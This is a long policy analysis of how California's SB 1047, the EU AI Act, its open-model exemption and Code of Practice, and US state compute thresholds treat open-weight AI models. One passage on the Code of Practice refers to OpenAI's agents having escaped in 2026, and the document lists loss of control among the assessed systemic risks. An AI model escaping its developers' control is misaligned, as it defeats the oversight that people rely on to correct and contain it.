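Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it did not consider whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

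Although Newsom vetoed the bill, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought the state might need its own law if Congress did nothing. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said Newsom had criticized the bill in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's advice while there was still time to amend the bill.

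The veto message did not mention open-source AI, modified copies or the shutdown requirement. Its complaint about high-risk settings came closest to the open-AI coalition's case, because it resembles the argument for regulating uses rather than models. Its other main reason was that small models could be riskier than large ones, which a coalition of industry groups led by the Chamber of Commerce had already told senators in the spring.

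Open developers had little reason to welcome Newsom's argument that the thresholds covered too few models. Mozilla worried that they would come to cover too many, including those of start-ups and universities. A bill that followed Newsom's reasoning might have applied to small models that open developers could afford to train, which SB 1047 had deliberately excluded.

Newsom had sounded closer to the open-AI coalition earlier in September. At Dreamforce, a conference hosted by the software company Salesforce, he said that California must lead on AI regulation because the federal government was not acting, according to AP's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures* (2024). But he also worried there that the bill would have a chilling effect, particularly on open source. That concern may well have influenced his veto. He left it out of his formal reasons,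 however, so legislators got no guidance on whether the original developer should answer for copies that other people modify.

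## The EU AI Act and the exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act gives developers of open models their own legal category, unlike California's SB 1047, from which legislators deleted the definition of open-source AI. These developers are exempt from some of the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models unless their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, so advocates of open AI and advocates of frontier safety each got part of what they had asked for.

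### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, covered finished AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and placed most of its duties on the high-risk ones. A developer who only published a model had almost no duties. From 2021, the Future of Life Institute objected to this gap, arguing that a small European company building a product on somebody else's model could neither inspect the model properly nor repair it, so the model's developer should have duties too. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute made a similar demand, supported by more than 50 researchers and organisations.

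The Council of the European Union, which represents the governments of the member states, agreed in December 2022 to apply many of the high-risk duties to "general purpose AI systems", including open-source ones. In June 2023 the European Parliament instead wrote a separate article, 28b, for "foundation models". It would have required the models' developers to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, run a quality management system, log energy use and keep documents for ten years.

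### What the open developers asked for in 2023

The Parliament's negotiators had planned to exempt free and open-source AI components unless they were used in a system that was prohibited, high-risk or subject to transparency duties. By late March 2023 they had added a sentence excluding general-purpose models from the exemption. Eight organisations, including EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, Wikimedia and GitHub, wrote to the negotiators on 14 April, according to Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023).

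In the letter, Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*, the signatories accepted rules for commercial and high-risk open systems and asked the negotiators to strike only the new sentence. EleutherAI had released 154 versions of each of 16 models so that scientists could study how models change during training. Under the draft, it might have had to make nearly 2,500 entries in an EU database for models it never offered as a product.

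The Parliament kept the sentence. In July six of the organisations published a longer policy paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They argued that a quality management system presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law. Volunteers often train models on computers they don't own, so they cannot measure the energy used. EleutherAI had been an informal group of volunteers for nearly three years, and such a group may not exist ten years later to keep the documents.

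These are good objections on behalf of volunteers but weak ones on behalf of Meta or Mistral, which have lawyers and permanent staff. The paper also barely addresses criminals who retrain a published model, which was already the other coalition's main concern about open release.

The six organisations made five requests. They asked legislators to define "AI components", to state that collaborating on components and uploading them to a public repository would not trigger duties, and to create an AI Office that worked with open-source developers. They also wanted the research exemption to allow limited real-world testing. Their fifth request was for two levels of duty for foundation models. Every model put on the market would have to meet basic requirements for transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment. Heavier duties would apply only to models that companies deployed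 commercially or that passed a threshold set and reviewed by the AI Office. Leading advocates of open AI had therefore proposed special rules for some models in writing before the final negotiations began.

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes large datasets for training image models, organised a separate appeal, *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. Its supporters included the computer scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter and an association of more than 400 German AI companies. They asked for rules that open researchers could reasonably follow, requirements proportional to risk, and public supercomputers, warning that Europe would otherwise depend on a few foreign companies. They also wanted developers to test the highest-risk systems on the public machines under strong security controls, which many people in the frontier-safety coalition could have supported.

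### The attempt to replace binding rules with codes of conduct

In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models. Developers would publish documents describing each model's abilities and limits and follow a code of conduct, with no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the risks came from uses of AI, not from the technology itself. Mistral, then seven months old, was lobbying for the same approach with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was by then its adviser and a shareholder. That month, Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, was publicly comparing language models to programming languages.

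The Parliament's negotiators refused to give up binding duties for the most powerful models. The Future of Life Institute campaigned against the proposal, and scientists including Yoshua Bengio spoke out against it. They feared it would leave the companies with the most to gain from a dangerous release to regulate themselves. The open groups had not asked for self-regulation either. In their July paper, they accepted legal duties for every foundation model on the market, so on this point Hugging Face was closer to the Parliament than to Mistral.

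On 9 December 2023 the negotiators reached a deal that included binding duties and fines, and let developers use a code of practice to show compliance. In February 2024 Mistral released its best model, Mistral Large, only as a paid closed service and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the Parliament complained that they had listened to Mistral because they saw it as a champion of European open-source AI.

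### What an open model escapes and what it keeps

Article 53 sets out the duties of every developer of a general-purpose model, Article 54 requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The exemptions are in Articles 53(2) and 54(6).

| Duty | Closed model | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
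|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities, 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model, 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law, 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content, 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere, 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
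| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, 55 | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

*Recital 104* of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that accompany its articles, gives the legislators' reasoning. People can already inspect an open model, so the Act relaxes the duties meant to make models transparent. But publishing weights does not necessarily reveal what the developer trained the model on or how it respected copyright, so the Act keeps the duties on those two subjects. If a model poses systemic risk, its openness is not a sufficient reason to exempt the developer from the Act's obligations.

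The exemption thus rewards openness as a form of transparency and does not depend on open models being harmless. This is consistent, because seeing how a dangerous model works doesn't make it less dangerous. The reasoning is weaker on documentation, since open developers may skip documenting how they trained and tested a model and what the tests showed, and nobody can learn this from the weights.

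In *Open source and AI*, the French consultancy inno3 calls the exemption largely formal because the copyright and training-data duties remain. Those may well be the hardest for a small group. But a company in the United States or China that publishes a modest model under a free licence avoids a good deal of paperwork and does not need a representative in Europe.

### What counts as open

The Act's test is easier to pass than the Open Source Initiative's definition in that it does not require a developer to publish the training code or describe the data in detail, beyond the summary that every developer must provide. The developer must still publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model.

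Jordan Maris, who now works for the Open Source Initiative in Brussels, claimed to have created the exemption in an earlier job with the EU. In a discussion of the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, Maris recalled that nobody knew at the time what open-source AI meant. According to Maris, a large technology company had been telling legislators that open weights were enough, which appealed to them because it let them avoid difficult questions about training data.

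The Commission tightened the test in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a company with very many users to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licence contains that last condition, so Llama models do not qualify, although Meta has long called them open source. Unlike the Open Source Initiative's definition, the guidelines allow some restrictions for public safety, if they are proportionate and do not single out particular groups.

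Charging money was another point of dispute. In March 2024 the Center for Data Innovation's *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (2024) warned that a company would lose the exemption by selling technical support or using targeted advertising to cover its costs. The guidelines addressed much of this concern by allowing a developer to sell optional support or a premium version as long as the model itself stays free and usable without them. The developer loses the exemption if users must buy support to run the model, if it hosts the model only on its own paid or advertising-funded site, or if it requires users to provide personal data for any purpose other than security before they can access the model.

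A developer can also avoid the Act's duties by clearly excluding the EU from the places where people may distribute and use its model. Anyone who then builds the model into a product sold in Europe becomes the model's provider. The duties therefore pass to someone who did not train the model and may know little about it, which is close to the outcome the Future of Life Institute had complained about in 2021.

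### Which of the five requests succeeded

1. Legislators defined AI components. The European Commission's *Recital 103* says that they cover the software and data of an AI system, including general-purpose models.
2. They mostly refused to treat uploading as a neutral act. The recital says that publishing a component in an open repository does not by itself count as making money from it. But under the guidelines, a developer that uploads a general-purpose model to a public repository has put it on the market and is its provider. The site that hosts the files is not, which protects Hugging Face more than its users.
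3. They created the AI Office and an Advisory Forum. The forum held only its second meeting on 16 November 2026, when members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office as one of two co-chairs, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes.
4. They granted the research request in part. The rules for general-purpose models do not cover models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, but the Act's general exclusion for research still does not extend to testing in real-world conditions.
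5. They adopted two levels of duty. For open models at the lower level they went further than the paper had proposed, since its signatories had been willing to accept documentation and risk assessment for every model on the market.

The groups lost mainly on the second request, and that loss has mild consequences for a small model. The fifth request mattered most, and winning it made the definition of the upper level far more important than the exemption itself.

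### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 state duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice explains how developers can meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the AI Office by other means that it complies, and should expect more requests for information. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the text, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). The Commission received the final version in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Bengio had led one of the groups that drafted the safety rules, so the frontier-safety coalition had influence within the drafting process.

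The Open Source Initiative objected to early drafts that would have required developers to have an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do, and to prohibit certain uses. An open-source licence cannot include such restrictions because it must allow any use. The Open Source Initiative also pointed out that anyone who modified a model could drop the restrictions. When the second draft kept the requirements, it joined other organisations in a letter to the people chairing the drafting.

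The third draft, in March 2025, solved the problem. OpenForum Europe explained that a developer could answer "none exists" when asked for its policy. The draft also exempted free and open-source models from the copyright measure that required restrictions on use. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* noted that the final Code changed that measure again. It now asks open developers to warn users in the model's documentation that infringing copyright is prohibited, but does not require them to change the licence. The frontier-safety coalition lost nothing by this, since a ban that users can delete would not have prevented infringement.

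Hugging Face's larger complaint, made in *EU AI Act* (2025), was about the list of systemic risks that every developer at the upper level would have to assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It thought cyber offence was concrete enough to measure, but argued that there was no agreed scientific way to prove that a developer had been careful about the other three. It said a large company could produce tests that looked relevant, while a small open team that relied on shared scientific methods could not. It called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, and suggested moving the three disputed risks to a list that developers could consider voluntarily.

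Some of these objections look weaker now. After OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026, it is hard to dismiss loss of control as fiction, though the escape does not show that a small team could test for it in an accepted way. The objection to "harmful manipulation" is still strong, because the draft left developers to define both words. Hugging Face's staff pointed out that a developer's commercial interests might conflict with public health.

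The final Code kept all four risks. When the Commission began enforcing the rules, Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) again listed manipulation and loss of human control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

Safety groups thought the Code was too weak. The Future Society, a non-profit that had pressed for binding rules, objected that the AI Office would receive a developer's safety report only as the model reached the market, and that the drafters had cut back whistleblower protections. Digital-rights groups complained that the third draft left most risks to fundamental rights on the optional list.

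Hugging Face's staff and The Future Society both thought the drafters had given developers too much control over what outsiders would learn. Hugging Face's staff were disappointed that the third draft discouraged developers from sharing their evaluations and reserved information about energy use, personal data and some tests for the authorities. The Future Society wanted regulators to get safety information sooner, while Hugging Face wanted researchers and small companies to get it too. The two still disagreed about which risks developers should have to test for.

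By August 2025 the Code's signatories included closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and companies that publish weights, such as Mistral and IBM. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which also publishes weights, refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that publish weights therefore split over the Code, and Mistral signed despite having fought binding rules in 2023.

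### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes or have a model taken off the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, including many open models still in use, have until August 2027 to comply. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

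The Commission's power to remove a model is much weaker when the model is open, because the Commission can make the developer stop offering the files but cannot easily reach copies already downloaded. Open models are easier to test, because the AI Office can download them without asking the developer for access. Chang (2026), in *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models*, reported that the EU was testing Chinese open-weight models in October 2026.

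The Commission's first known use of its powers concerned systemic risk. In late August it confirmed that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026). The Commission did not publish the full list, so outsiders cannot tell whether any developer of open models received a request. The article also describes a gap in the Act, whose definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and development before release. The summer's incidents involved models that laboratories were still testing. The gap helps closed laboratories more than open ones, because a closed laboratory can run a powerful model internally for months, arguably outside these rules, whereas an open developer comes under them the day it uploads the files.

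Legislators amended the Act just before enforcement began, through a simplification law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law mainly delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the open-source exemption, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026.

One amendment in the Omnibus may still affect open developers. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the ban covers providers if such images are a reasonably foreseeable result of their system and they have not taken adequate technical precautions. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The Act's prohibitions apply to open-source systems too, as Osborne's *What Open Source Developers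 Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) had warned. Because the ban applies to systems, someone who publishes only the weights of an image model may fall outside it. A developer who publishes a working image generator is probably covered, and would have to decide whether a filter that users can delete is an adequate precaution.

### How much the exemption settled

The exemption has largely ended the argument for most open developers. EleutherAI's research models would be exempt from the duties it complained about in its 2023 letter, the Code no longer conflicts with open-source licences, and the Omnibus left these terms in place. The remaining dispute is about the cost of the copyright policy and the training-data summary, duties that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

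For the most capable models, the dispute has moved to the definition of systemic risk. The Act defines it as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, can spread widely, and affects the EU market because of the models' reach or serious foreseeable harm. The words "specific to" exclude dangers that weaker models pose just as much, which brings the definition closer to the marginal-risk test that the open-AI coalition wants. But the definition does not compare an open model with an equally capable closed one, the comparison that matters most when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model.

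The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that line. Osborne cited a count by Epoch AI, a research group, of 25 models above the threshold in February 2025. They included Mistral Large 2, whose weights anyone could download, though only for research and non-commercial use. The Code's drafters expected the upper level to cover between 5 and 15 companies. Hugging Face's staff doubted that the number would stay so low, because small teams were increasingly matching the best models by building on other people's open work.

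An open developer at the upper level faces much the same problem that SB 1047 would have created. Article 55 requires it to reduce systemic risks that may come from the use of its model, but it cannot control that use after publication. Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle whether safeguards that users can remove count toward this duty. If the Commission decides that they do not, some models will have to stay closed or lack the dangerous abilities, whereas if it decides that they do, the duty will mean little for open models.

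## Computing power as the line between regulated and unregulated models

Whether the EU's heavier duties apply to an open model usually depends on how much computing power its developer used to train it. American legislators adopted the same kind of test with a higher threshold. People in industry and government agree on few concrete proposals for AI law, but most think it should treat the most advanced systems as a separate category, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. They disagree about how to identify those systems.

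### How developers count the operations

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission describes two ways to estimate training computation. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the average share of that speed the chips achieve. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at half their peak speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, and the guidelines use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so:

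C = 10,000 × 7,776,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 3.8×10^25

This training run used almost four times the computing power of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but well under half of California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The same chips would need about 234 days to reach 10^26.

The other method starts from the model's design. For many language models, C is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6×10^25 operations. The formula assumes the model uses all its parameters for every token, which many recent models do not.

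Developers also have to decide which operations to include. The Commission counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private synthetic data (training text that a model wrote), including text the developer threw away. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model that the developer used for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 8×10^24 operations could have slightly exceeded 10^25.

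### The case for thresholds and the case against

A developer reserves its chips long before training ends, so it can know in advance whether a law based on computing power will apply. Tests of the model's abilities would come too late for this. The EU AI Act therefore requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations, even if training has not finished.

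Computing power rises roughly with a model's ability, and also with the cost of training it. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the cost of the largest training runs at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A high threshold therefore exempts small developers automatically. Governments could also see who was training large models by tracking chips and energy, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains.

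In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the best-known defence of thresholds, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend them as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, but do not think the filter is sufficient by itself. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts that much of the criticism of thresholds is reasonable, and says laws rely on them mainly because they are easy to use.

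Andreessen Horowitz called SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations arbitrary, and in one sense it was. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), who had disagreed about the bill, write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research finding shows models above the threshold to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. But they add that the law routinely uses rough proxies. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is arbitrary in the same way, and it works because faster cars do more damage.

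The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticized the use of computing power as a proxy for risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's argument that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which would make any threshold fixed in law short-sighted. Hooker was mainly worried that such a threshold would miss dangerous models. Mozilla had the more practical worry that SB 1047's threshold would soon cover start-ups and universities training harmless models, as large training runs became cheaper.

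These criticisms are less damaging to Heim and Koessler's proposal to use a threshold as a filter than to a law that uses one as its only test. A rough threshold does little harm if officials look more closely at the models it catches and can also examine those it misses. The laws differ a good deal in how far they allow this.

### The lines compared

| Law | Computing power | Cost or revenue | Modified copies |
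|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Reporting above 10^26, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | No separate rule |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Above 10^26 | Computing cost above $100 million | New covered model if fine-tuning a covered model takes at least 3×10^25 and costs more than $10 million |
| EU AI Act with the 2025 guidelines | Above 10^23, usually a general-purpose model; above 10^25, presumed systemic risk | None | Modifier becomes the provider above one-third of the original model's computation |
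| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Fine-tuning counts toward 10^26 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Above 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois | Above 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California, with slightly different wording |

A tenfold change in the EU's lower threshold can matter to open developers. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's draft guidelines suggested 10^22 operations. The Commission raised the figure to 10^23 after deciding that some of its smaller examples, which academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover. The largest model in the set EleutherAI released for scientists to study training has about 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the design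 formula, that is roughly 2×10^22 operations, above the draft threshold and below the final one.

The EU's upper line is only a presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below it. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, a standard the Commission expects to rise over time. The developer has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot use its safeguards as grounds for exemption. If it could, closed developers would have an easy exemption that open ones lacked.

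The American state laws have no such procedure, so whether they cover a model depends only on whether its training used more than 10^26 operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. It must consider the views of the open-source community, whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. A threshold based on computing power makes coverage easy for developers to predict but hard for outsiders to verify. Only legislators can change the threshold.

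Unlike a fixed compute threshold, a cost test exempts larger training runs as chips get cheaper. By the hardware formula, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million hours of H100 time, or $112 million at an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour. If the price fell to $1, the run would cost $56 million and SB 1047 would not have covered it, although the model would be just as capable. The exemption protects small developers, but it also leaves more powerful models unregulated.

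### How many models have crossed the lines

According to Epoch AI, the first model estimated to have passed 10^26 was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast a median of 81 by the end of 2028, and 165 above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Many developers do not publish their training figures, so outside researchers have to estimate them from hardware or test results and cannot count the models exactly.

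Epoch AI counted 25 models above 10^25 in early 2025 and later raised its count to 33. The true number is probably much higher now. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass the line within months. Far more models were already above the EU's lower line of 10^23. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited at least 201, and another 126 that might be above it.

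Mozilla's warning now looks premature for a threshold of 10^26 operations. xAI was less than two years old when it released Grok-3, but it had raised billions of dollars. Almost half of the large models that Epoch AI tracked in 2024 had downloadable weights, and most of those had taken between 10^23 and 10^24 operations to train, at most a hundredth of California's threshold (Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*). Open developers have since trained larger models, but a university would still struggle to pay for a run of 10^26 operations.

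The warning was better founded in Europe, where the upper threshold is ten times lower. France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise it to spare local firms red tape, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists most worried about catastrophic risk, and other experts also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the classification.

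The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But as of April, the Commission had not committed to an update.

### Why smaller models can be as capable as larger ones

Later events have supported Hooker's objection more than Mozilla's. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in the same subjects.

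Some models do better when they use more computation to answer a question, and that computation does not count as training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below the training threshold might therefore perform like one above it. The effect has limits, since a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation. If the law also counted the computation used to answer questions, a model's legal status would depend on how people used it. That would be particularly awkward for open models, because a developer that has published its weights does not know how much computing power others will use to run them.

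Distillation creates another gap because a developer can give a small model many of a larger one's abilities with much less computation, and the Commission's method doesn't count the computation used to train the larger model. New York's legislators tried to deal with this in the RAISE Act. According to JD Supra, the version Governor Hochul first signed covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. The amended act has no such rule.

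Better training methods have a similar effect because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original computation, so it could make a model much more dangerous while barely changing the total.

Computing power has also become harder to measure. Most of the computation used in training once went into a single long run on internet text, but by 2025 industry observers thought that later stages took 10% to 20% of the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether failed runs and synthetic data should count, and how to treat a small model that uses a design discovered by a larger, regulated one. They feared that each state would answer differently. So far the states have mostly avoided such differences. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as following the core template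 of California's and New York's.

Europe and America still count computing power differently. Suppose a developer uses 8×10^25 operations to train a model and another 3×10^25 to generate private synthetic data for it. Under the European Commission's method, the total is 1.1×10^26. California's law lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that its total was 8×10^25.

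A computing threshold is still a reasonable way to find the companies that train the largest models, but it is much worse at finding every model that could do serious harm. Open models have usually been trained with less computing power than the best closed ones, so a threshold could well miss a dangerous open model.

### One open model and two fine-tuners

Suppose a developer trains an open model with 6×10^25 operations. One company fine-tunes it with 2.5×10^25 operations and another with 5×10^25, and both offer their versions in Europe and California. Both amounts are very large for fine-tuning, and the Commission concedes that few modifications are currently large enough to meet its test.

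In the EU, all three probably have duties. The original model is above 10^25, so the Act presumes systemic risk and the exemption for open models does not apply. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than one-third of the original model's computation. The original took 6×10^25, so the cutoff here is 2×10^25, and both companies exceed it. Because the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that their versions do too, and each company must notify the Commission. The guidelines limit the companies' duties on documentation, copyright and training data to what they changed, but do not limit their duties on systemic risk in the same way.

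The guidelines are not binding, and the one-third figure is only an indication of when a model has changed significantly. The Commission chose a proportion because teaching a larger model the same amount of new material takes more computation. As a result, the first company's 2.5×10^25 operations would have been under the line if it had started from a more powerful model that took 10^26 operations to train, because a third of that is about 3.3×10^25.

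The original developer can also help fine-tuners by publishing how much computation it used to train the model. If they cannot find out or estimate that figure for a model with systemic risk, the guidelines replace the one-third test with a threshold of a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24. In this example, that threshold would be a sixth of the one based on the actual figure.

California's law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. It does not cover the original developer, whose model used 6×10^25, or the first company, whose version totals 8.5×10^25. The second company's version totals 1.1×10^26. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reads the law as counting the original training and later fine-tuning together, so this version appears to be a frontier model.

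It is less clear that the second company is a "frontier developer", the kind of company that has duties under the law. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the law's specifications. The company used only 5×10^25 operations. It could argue that the rest counts as the original developer's. The state could reply that the specifications expressly include the original training run.

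The company's reading seems stronger, because the words about what the person has used would otherwise have very little effect. The rule on adding earlier training would still apply to a developer that builds on its own older model. But California would then have a frontier model for which nobody had any duties as a frontier developer. New York's amended act, as published by the New York State Senate (2026), has the same wording and so the same problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host, license or build applications on other people's models are exempt, but heavy fine-tuning goes beyond those activities.

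The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the bill text from before the governor signed it, omits the words about what the person has used. It refers to someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which makes it somewhat easier to include the second company. SB 1047 would have covered none of the three companies, because its rule on fine-tuning applied only to models originally trained with more than 10^26 operations.

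### From the size of the model to the size of the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan concluded that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models. They suggested that it could apply to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, or on computing power. A company that released a small but very capable model would still be covered if it spent enough overall. The law could also address dangers that don't come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or the theft of a new training method. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, because their products change faster than legislators can keep up with. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected such a law to cover five to ten American firms and did not say how strict its requirements should be.

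People who had disagreed about SB 1047 could agree on this proposal partly because it put off the contentious question of what the covered companies must do. But it also addressed a defect in the bill, since o1-mini's size would no longer have mattered.

The states adopted only part of the idea. SB 53, which became law less than three months later, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and it reserves its heaviest duties for those that also pass a revenue test. Those with less revenue have lighter duties, chiefly publishing a short report on each model and reporting serious incidents. New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for frontier models, and exempted accredited universities doing academic research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More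 Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced this definition with California's test of $500 million in revenue.

A revenue test and a spending test can cover different companies. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing to sell could outspend most of its rivals on research and still avoid the heavier duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would probably cover it. A revenue test also protects universities less than it might seem to. SB 53 has no academic exemption, and a large private university can take in more than $500 million a year. Such a university would have the full duties if it trained a model above 10^26 operations, even one it gave away.

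The American laws largely resolve Mozilla's 2024 complaint for small open developers. A volunteer group or research non-profit will not have $500 million in revenue, however cheap computing power becomes, so it would have the lighter duties at most. The revenue test does not help Meta or Nvidia, which publish weights and earn far more than that, but their size was never what made the rules hard for open developers. The EU has no comparable test, so a small team that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model has the same basic obligations as Google. Small teams can still reasonably object to this, and raising the threshold would only postpone the problem.

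Other critics want to replace computing power as the criterion. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct CAISI, the federal testing centre, to develop and update a definition based on dangerous abilities. Such a definition would follow the risk more closely, but a developer might not know whether the law covered its model until it had finished training it.

The US executive branch is considering a version of company-based regulation that would go further than the state laws. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation, which would make and enforce rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does for American stockbrokers. Every frontier developer would have to obey its rules but could appeal to the supervising agency and then to federal court. Critics worry that the industry would capture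 it. Open developers would have particular reason to worry if closed laboratories held most of the votes, because those laboratories could adopt rules on controlling models after release that only a company hosting its own model could follow.

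## Published safety plans, incident reports and public computing

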